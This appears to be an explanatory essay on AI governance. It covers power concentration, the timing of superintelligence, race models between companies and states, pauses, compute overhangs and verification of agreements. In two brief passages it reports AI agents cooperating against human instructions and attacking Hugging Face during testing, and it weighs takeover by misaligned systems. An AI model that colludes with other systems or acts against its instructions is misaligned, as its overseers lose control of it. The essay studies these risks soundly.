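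Every ruler so far has been restrained by the need for soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. The danger is that AI doing their jobs might always obey. Solving misalignment would not remove this danger and could make it worse, because AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would also obey a dictator. A human ruler might still value other people's lives more than a misaligned AI would, but could use AI to keep the same policies in force long after the ruler's death.

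A joint institution, run by many governments, is the most promising form. It could give each member a veto over major decisions, publish its reasons, and let members replace its leaders. It would not need to govern everything, because Bostrom's argument supports only the power to settle the most dangerous disputes between states and to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. But the argument doesn't rule out a worse route to the same power. Bostrom admits that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also, in theory, satisfy it.

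### When slowing down concentrates power

Slowing AI down could make a single ruler less likely or more likely. It gives rivals time to catch up and governments time to pass laws, but Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, fears that international restraint would put AI development under the control of one project or one country. He raises this concern in an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where he still supports restraining AI when safety requires it.

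Restraint within a single country has less of this problem. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could work the same way. Each company would send it confidential evidence that its next model was safe, and the regulator would decide whether to approve the model without controlling it. A company that slowed down on its own would centralise power even less.

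Rival states have no neutral regulator that both trust. Inspectors might need to know how an American model worked to judge whether it was safe. If some inspectors were Chinese, the United States would expect its secrets to leak, and China would have the same worry about American inspectors. Governments could solve this by sharing everything and building advanced AI in one joint project, or the strongest country could enforce limits on everyone else. Both solutions concentrate power, and the second might depend on AI-powered military dominance.

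Enforcement is another problem, because inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily, but a few people improving an algorithm are much harder to detect. Being highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing secret research would require surveillance that Carlsmith describes as "extremely scary in itself".

Carlsmith does not conclude that restraint makes concentrated power more likely overall. Unrestrained development could also leave one company or government in charge, and a slower pace would give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. Even a government that doesn't fear misalignment might join an agreement to stop its rivals from gaining military supremacy. The agreement could divide oversight among independent bodies, require their actions to be made public, and expire unless its members renewed it.

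The strength of the authority needed probably depends most on how long the restraint lasts. Carlsmith thinks a broad coalition could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years mainly by controlling chips and data centres. A ban that lasted decades would have to control research too, because better algorithms would gradually let people build the same AI with less computing power. An agreement to pace AI for two or three years therefore needs a much weaker authority than one to stop it indefinitely.

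### Would many AGIs be safer?

If a single ruler is so dangerous, having many AGIs owned by different countries and companies might seem safer. Tarsney's result gives this some support. Where even the strongest cannot hope for near-absolute power, seeking power is risky and takes resources that an AI could use for its other goals. Bostrom also notes that competitors of similar strength might not find expansion worthwhile. And if one AGI fails or turns against people, the others might contain it.

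That protection depends on the AGIs failing at different times and in different ways. Systems trained by similar methods may share the same flaws. They may also cooperate against human instructions, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. An AGI that acts to stop a rival will not necessarily protect people. If none of the AGIs' goals include human welfare, a balance of power among them could still leave people with nothing.

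Having many AGIs would also bring back the problems that a singleton could solve. If each AGI could help its owner build a devastating weapon, more independent owners would mean more chances for one of them to use it. Competition could push them all to take risks that none would take without rivals, or to spend ever more on defence and less on anything people value. Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolution among competing agents to produce good outcomes.

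Such a world might not last either. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of world output. If growth speeds up with size, any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. They might all refuse to start, because anyone could end up in the next losing group. But that fear restrains them only if they foresee the danger, and a shared ideology or a binding promise within the winning bloc could remove the fear. The same reasoning applies to AGIs that can make credible deals with one another.

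Having many AGIs is therefore most useful when they stay close in ability, their owners can stop or replace them, and some shared rules cover the most dangerous technologies. Faster progress makes it harder to keep their abilities close and leaves less time to agree on the rules.

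## What does delay cost, and how long is it worth waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people now alive should wait for safer AI, given that they could die while waiting. In most of the cases he considers, the best wait is a few months or years, even when AI is very dangerous. Counting future generations as well changes the answer a great deal.

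### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares AI development to an operation on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will probably kill them eventually. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first.

Bostrom's simplest test compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year, the average person would live another 1,400 years or so. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

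(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

That threshold falls sharply if people care less about the distant future. If each year of life counts about 3 percent less than the one before, then in Bostrom's formulas 1,400 years count as about 33 years, and 40 years count as about 18, so the threshold falls to 44 percent. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the threshold rises to 72 percent. Moderate risk aversion, of the kind that makes most people refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, lowers it from there to about 61 percent.

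The gain in lifespan matters just as much. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold without any of these adjustments would be 33 percent instead of 97.

### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom therefore calculates the best date when safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. These are some of the results without discounting or risk aversion:

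| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

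Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, the risk is soon too small to justify waiting longer, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by 1 percent of its current level, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point, while each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year.

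Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow. In that example, a discount rate of 3 percent a year changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without the discount.

The first row is hard to accept as advice, because it implies that people who believe safety research achieves nothing should launch immediately, even at an 80 percent risk of extinction. This follows from comparing a small chance of living 1,400 years with a certainty of living about 40, and from giving no value to anyone born later.

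### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a possible pause between building it and putting it into wide use. Before AGI, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress early in this pause, then slower progress as researchers solve the easier problems.

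In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. When AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for the next twelve months. The rate then drops back to 5 percent and eventually to 2 percent. With discounting, moderate risk aversion and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rapid progress does. The risk at launch would still be about 20 percent.

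If people could also bring AGI forward, the best choice in this scenario would be to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years. That would raise the risk at launch to about 26 percent, but many people who would have died in those five years would live to see AGI. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk were 80 percent, skipping ahead would no longer be worthwhile.

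This strategy depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumes, and on AI being harmless until the launch. Gan, whose model includes danger from every system along the way, points out that later research may be more productive but doesn't protect against earlier dangers. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing, is an example of such a danger.

Bostrom also considers a case where nobody knows the starting risk, which could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. The pause averages about a year if the starting risk was 1 percent, and five and a half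 years if it was 99 percent.

In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk. People still do better overall because they can launch the safer systems early. But tests help only if decision-makers would delay after a bad result.

### When to stop waiting

A simpler model, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), gives a rule that works for either a person or a whole civilisation. Let P be the chance that launching superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and suppose safety research makes P fall at a rate k. Let m be the background risk, and assume that a successful launch removes it. The chance of surviving both the wait and a launch at time t is

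e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting slightly longer lowers the risk of the launch at a rate of kP. It also adds background risk at a rate of m, but that matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m(1 − P). The best time to launch is when the gain and the cost are equal:

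kP = m(1 − P), which gives P = m ÷ (m + k)

While P is above that level, waiting improves the odds. Once it is below, waiting makes them worse.

Suppose P starts at 50 percent and k is 0.25 a year, so P falls by about 22 percent each year. For a person with a background risk of 2.5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when P reaches 9 percent, after about 7 years. For a civilisation with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best time is when P reaches 0.4 percent, after about 19 years.

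A launch after 7 years gives the person a 77 percent chance of surviving, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch. Waiting 19 years would lower that chance to 61 percent, because the person would be more likely to die of other causes first. The civilisation's chance would rise from 90 percent with a launch after 7 years to 98 percent after 19. The 12-year difference between the dates comes entirely from whether the aim is the person's survival or the civilisation's.

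The 2.5 percent annual death rate that Bostrom uses probably overstates the harm of short delays. It comes from dividing one by 40 years of remaining life, and would mean about 200 million deaths next year. The real number is about 60 million, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, because most people are far from old age. The rate would rise as people now alive aged, but 0.75 percent is much closer to the truth for a wait of a few years.

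| Rate at which AI risk falls (k) | Background risk 2.5% a year | Background risk 0.75% a year | Background risk 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 0.25 | 7 years | 11 years | 19 years |
| 0.05 | 8 years | 27 years | 65 years |
| 0.01 | Launch now | 15 years | 170 years |

All of these waits are for a starting risk of 50 percent. The speed of safety research matters less to people with a high background risk, because a long wait is too risky for them in any case.

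### Existing people and future generations

By Bostrom's own summary, his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows that, counting everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, for example, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would save, on average, a hundredth of it, or ten million years. On this view, the main drawback of delay is the risk that some other catastrophe destroys civilisation in the meantime.

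Carlsmith considers both existing people and future generations, using background risks of 0.75 percent a year for individuals and 0.1 percent for civilisation. He estimates that waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Binder's rule gives slightly lower figures. At a 50 percent risk, waiting must lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points a year to be justified for individuals' sake, and by 0.05 for civilisation's.

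Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. In the example above, the risk falls by 11 percentage points in the first year. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years, and potentially much longer. He also criticises people who would wait for a formal proof of safety, or who support long delays over a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast it is falling. Under Binder's rule, a civilisation whose AI risk had fallen to 0.3 percent should launch even if researchers could still reduce it further.

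These estimates assume that people could start and end a slowdown cleanly, which Carlsmith and Bostrom both doubt. A badly run pause could do far more harm than estimated.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's decision to study only people now alive. Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy, but Häggström thinks it will encourage recklessness and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part first. Häggström also argues that the calculation leaves out what people want. He says most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, and few would answer even 1 percent. Häggström believes that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never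 mentions consent.

Readers raised similar objections in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One said that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and predicted that accelerationists would quote the essay as support. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He replied that he does not necessarily endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it might be part of a more reasonable view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also told a commenter that the 97 percent test shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable.

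Bostrom argues that concern for family can favor either a later or an earlier launch. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to launch sooner to save their parents. That is a fair point about people already alive, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Someone else replied that falling birth rates and ordinary politics show how little most people care about distant generations. That may be right, but even a little concern for them changes the result. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch date for existing people at 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their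 life expectancy for future generations, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of 6 percent.

Existing people would not all choose the same launch date. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive even a short delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over as evidence against the objection that people who have already had a full life lose less by dying. More than two thirds of the patients were willing to give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

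### Trading extinction risk for growth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer, and economists have asked how much extinction risk that would justify. Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper in which the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which is the γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. According to Gan, Jones's work from 2024 and 2025 also covers how much to spend on reducing the risk.

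An invented example shows why γ matters so much. Suppose a year of life at today's living standards has a value of 6, and consuming 1 percent more adds 0.01 to it. If γ is 1, becoming 50 times richer raises the value to 9.9, so people should accept a risk of up to 39 percent to get there, and up to 54 percent to become 1,000 times richer. But if γ is 2, no amount of wealth can raise the value above 7, so the most they should accept is about 14 percent.

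*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same pattern in a different model. When γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, and faster growth hardly changes that. When γ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and more still if growth is faster. Since γ is typically about 1.5, greater wealth alone is a weak reason to risk extinction.

Longer lives are a much stronger reason to hurry, because another decade of good life may matter as much as the decade before. Jones finds that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality, so the case for hurrying depends mainly on medical advances.

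### Uncertain benefits and uncertain progress

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would extend life to 1,400 years. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait in Bostrom's formula would roughly double, from 9.4 years to 19.5, assuming a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, perhaps with help from weaker AI, and fewer people would then die during a delay. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which mortality falls to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists but before anyone uses it widely. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom considers such a sudden improvement unlikely, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people.

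The rate of safety progress is even harder to estimate. In the models, k is a known number, but Gan stresses that regulators would have to set rules before learning how productive safety research is. If it is productive, a short delay would improve safety a lot; otherwise, the same improvement may take years. A company that stopped training new models and used all its chips to serve customers would also learn much less about safety than one that moved those chips to safety research.

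Background risk may rise during a pause, because existing AI could make attacks and wars more likely. If the background risk to civilisation were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1, the best wait in the worked example would fall from 19 years to 10. Carlsmith notes that superintelligence might leave much of this danger in place, at least for some years. Waiting would then add less risk, because people would face the remaining danger whether or not they launched it.

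Rising background risk also weakens the case for pausing late. Carlsmith gives it as a reason to pause earlier, before dangerous abilities have spread, whereas Bostrom prefers to pause once researchers have a finished system to study. In Binder's model, for a given starting risk, the best chance of survival depends only on the ratio of m to k. A late pause is therefore better only if the finished system speeds up safety research by a larger factor than advanced AI has raised the background risk. In the worked example, if safety research became four times as fast but the background risk had risen tenfold, civilisation's best chance of survival would fall from 98 percent to 95 percent.

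## Would rivals or stored-up progress defeat a slowdown?

Working out how long to delay AI is useful only if someone can make every developer wait. Several companies and at least two governments are advancing AI, and each may keep going because it expects the others to. Even if they all stopped together, chips and ideas would accumulate during the pause and could make the restart more dangerous.

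### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer neither racing to both racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view before criticising it. In its example, two countries each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing therefore earns a country 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of nothing if its rival races, so both race and get 2 points each.

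Carlsmith thinks the real situation may be closer to a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag only if the other does. Carlsmith imagines a 50 percent risk of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing against a patient rival then raises the risk by 40 percentage points, which a country might refuse to accept even for the chance to lead the world.

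Whether it refuses depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. Suppose a country values a world led by itself at 1, extinction at 0 and a world led by its rival at v, and expects patience on both sides to produce something halfway between the two. Rushing against a patient rival is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2

which is higher whenever v is above about 0.11. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint unless the country thinks its rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction.

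If the rival is already rushing, joining the race is usually better. Staying out is worth 0.4v, while joining an evenly matched race is worth 0.25 + 0.2v, which is more for any v up to 1. It is therefore stable for both countries to rush or for both to hold back, and their expectations about each other decide which happens. Carlsmith warns that assuming the rival will race can make it true. But if two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, staying out can be best whatever the rival does. If a two-way race carried a 75 percent risk, a country would do better to stay out whenever v was above about 0.45.

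All this assumes that governments believe in the danger. A government that thought superintelligence was almost certainly safe would rush regardless and see no point in an agreement.

### Why companies race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of such a race in 2016. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the model showed how competitors skimp on safety to win, and how knowing too much about one another's progress makes this worse.

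*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing. The company that gets ahead may win a commercial prize, and each company considers only its own losses from a catastrophe that would ruin them all. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Gan sets the model up so that racing companies devote half and, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example, get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that best served the companies' joint interest would cut that share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent.

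The difference comes from how much a month of delay must improve safety to be worthwhile. Under the common rule, it must lower the cumulative hazard by 0.0025 to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing company would wait only for a reduction of about 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 comes from the later profits, 0.005 from ignoring the danger to the other two companies, and 0.075 from the fear of losing the prize.

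Competition for the prize and companies' failure to count all the danger from their own research reinforce each other. If speed no longer helped a company win, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 12 percent. If companies still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Removing either reason would achieve most of what the common rule does. Averaging the effects of removing the prize first and removing it second, Gan attributes 65 percent of the extra risk to the prize, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. These figures don't measure real companies, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make companies spend half their computing power on research.

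One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would only cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would still be 57 percent.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work. That could be why some company leaders ask for regulation while spending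 billions on speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. They find that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up. In both models, a race with fewer competitors is safer. Gan's model puts the risk at 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four. But merging companies to make the race safer would also remove the competitors that stop any one of them from dominating.

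Gan finds that the race could also end if every company published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. But foreign rivals could read them too, which would move the problem from companies to countries.

### When a government would rather stop

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. They model two states that each either pause or race, and they assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think losing control would be.

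A simplified version shows how the last of these matters. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. If two evenly matched states pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. If one races alone, with a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise certain victory, it gets 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is then the better reply to a pause if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If the loser would still get 0.3, perhaps through trade and shared cures, the threshold drops to about 1.3. Promising to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause easier to agree on.

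The full model has four possible results. Both states may pause willingly, both may race, or both may be willing to pause only if they trust each other. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A race is most likely when the two are nearly level. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive. As the technology gets closer, growing confidence that it can be built pushes states towards racing, while growing fear of a catastrophe pushes them towards pausing.

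Roussel and colleagues think fear is growing, but concede that there is little room for a moratorium now. They cite open letters from leading researchers and polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence about governments, and none of it concerns China's. Two of them also work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a prohibition.

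### The case for winning

The main argument for racing is that somebody worse might otherwise win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose work on growth and existential risk favours faster progress, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". This argument depends on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, an authoritarian state might use that power to make its rule permanent, and such a state is racing or soon will be. After researchers called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion.

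Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. A country that puts speed first has less time for caution, and a misaligned AI would threaten the winner as well as everyone else. A race could also provoke a preventive war, and being first might not bring domination. They accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but no rival's choice is certain, and racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They prefer cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

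Their view that no race to AGI was under way in 2025 is hard to defend for the United States, whose AI Action Plan that year had "Winning the Race" in its title. But a government that says it is racing can still be open to a deal.

Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit that restraint could help authoritarian states. If a rival's victory meant permanent dictatorship, v in the stag hunt above would be close to zero, and a country should rush even against a patient rival. The case for racing is therefore strongest for people who think a rival's victory would be permanent and nearly worthless, and weakest for those who mainly fear losing control of the AI.

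### How long the American lead would last

A country that pauses alone can stay ahead only until its rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about seven months behind, but nobody can measure the gap precisely because companies don't release their best models, and a single theft could close much of it.

A halted leader could stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy and slows down. A follower that starts six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from copying needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month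 catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, whose range for the lead is four to eight months. The model describes a generic leader and follower, not the United States and China.

Carlsmith gets a longer estimate by considering computing power. According to research he cites, the amount needed to reach a given level of AI halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years. The halving time is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so catching up could take anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years. Algorithms might also improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or faster if AI did the research.

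What a pause achieves also depends on what happens to the country that finishes second. These are Gan's results for the risk of a catastrophe anywhere in the world:

| Policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger for both | If the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
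| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

The middle column assumes that the winner can stop its rival's AI from causing a catastrophe, which might require the kind of dominance that people who fear a single AGI want to prevent. Without that assumption, a pause by one country barely helps, because the follower still goes through the dangerous period and learns about safety only half as fast. The leader could help by sharing its safety research. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94 percent would fall to 47 percent.

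Slowing at the wrong time can increase the risk. In the same model, a domestic limit on monthly risk, which slows the leader most when its AI is most capable, raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent because the follower catches up just as both countries' systems become most dangerous. Protecting research secrets would give the leader more time. Halving the rate at which the follower copies adds about three months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity, as export controls on chips might, adds a little over one month.

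### Stored-up progress

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The list describes how each could happen but gives no evidence of how likely it is. One of the most serious is an overhang, where progress stored up during a pause, such as unused chips or ideas, allows a sudden jump when the pause ends.

Gan's equations for *Agreements Have a Clock* show how large an overhang might get. They assume that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, and that progress increases with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. If the dangerous period would take 18 months without a pause, then after a pause of d months it takes T months, where

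2^(d/12) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^1.5 − 1

| Length of pause | Time to pass through the dangerous period afterwards | Delay in reaching the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause therefore delays the end by only about five months, and after a three-year pause people have less than four months to react to changes that would otherwise have taken a year and a half. The risk still falls in Gan's model, because safety research done during the pause protects every later system. But the model assumes that the hazard of each step does not depend on speed, so the benefit is smaller than in the model if a sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress.

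Nobody has tested this by pausing frontier AI. The calculation probably overstates the overhang if companies buy fewer chips when they cannot use them for research, though they might keep buying them to serve customers. An agreement could reduce the problem by limiting new computing power as well as new models, and by easing the limits gradually. Carlsmith likewise prefers safety requirements at every new level of AI over a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

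### Other ways a pause can go wrong

Restrictions might move AI development to less careful developers. Bostrom worries about secret projects, uncooperative countries and exemptions for national security, which could shift work into the military and away from public scrutiny. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite an international ban, which had no effective system of verification. Carlsmith is more optimistic about restrictions within one country, because governments already outlaw some biological and chemical research and serious enforcement deters most people. Advanced AI also needs specialised chips that depend on a few suppliers, such as ASML and TSMC. A pause would be harder to evade if it covered military projects and tracked those chips from the factory.

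A pause could also deprive safety researchers of the systems they need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the common arguments for racing, and Bostrom prefers a late pause for the same reason. In Gan's results, a 12-month pause by the leader reduces risk far more if the leader uses its research computing for safety instead of for customers. This result depends on Gan's assumptions about how productive safety research is, but it supports reserving computing power for that research and letting researchers keep using the best existing models.

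Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use a pause to make people intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains, which is probably longer than a pause could last.

Political backlash is harder to predict. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners warn of disaster and none happens, they may lose credibility. Bostrom also fears that companies would unite against safety researchers, or that campaigners would become extreme. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and the companies carried on, yet researchers and the public kept supporting restrictions. That is some evidence against the idea that one ignored warning discredits the cause, but an actual pause that caused a recession could provoke a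 much stronger reaction.

The opposite danger is that a temporary pause never ends. The people in charge might always prefer to wait a little longer, because they are usually healthy enough to survive the delay. Competition makes this unlikely when only one company pauses, but a worldwide ban would leave no competitors to create that pressure. A fixed end date that governments must vote to extend would help, as would stating in advance what evidence would justify starting, extending or ending the pause.

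Bostrom finds a pause by a company with a clear lead relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. The leading companies are so close together that such a pause could last a few months at most. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to become bureaucratic or permanent. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, they might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

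### Checking that a rival has stopped

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors account for all large-scale computing. A country would declare its computing clusters and show that permitted activities explained all their use, leaving none for forbidden work. This would probably be less intrusive than accounting for algorithms or electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers similar checks, including where chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether model test results are genuine. Hidden chips and better algorithms remain weak points, so Carlsmith suggests tightening limits on computing power over time.

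Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan supposes that each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If the other side catches the cheating in time, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1. Once the chance of detection reaches about 32 percent, the expected payoff from cheating is no better than 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile even though it would still succeed about two thirds of the time.

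Inspectors have to detect a secret programme before it catches up with the leader, and this gets harder as chips accumulate. At the start of the pause, the follower's programme would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap has not changed. By then, inspectors need to find evidence twice as quickly, which costs more. After about 19 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement.

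Growth in computing power therefore shortens the life of an agreement as well as creating an overhang. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the longest an agreement could last would fall from 19 months to 11. Limiting new chips should make agreements last longer. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research extends the maximum to about 25 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable. That is still far short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project.

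The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The example also treats falling behind during the pause as a decisive loss, even though the leader in the model would still finish first after a three-year pause. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

Agreements are hardest between evenly matched rivals. A rival that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, that is too soon for an agreement to start. A balance of power may protect the world from a single dominant AGI, but it also leaves each side less time to respond if the other cheats.

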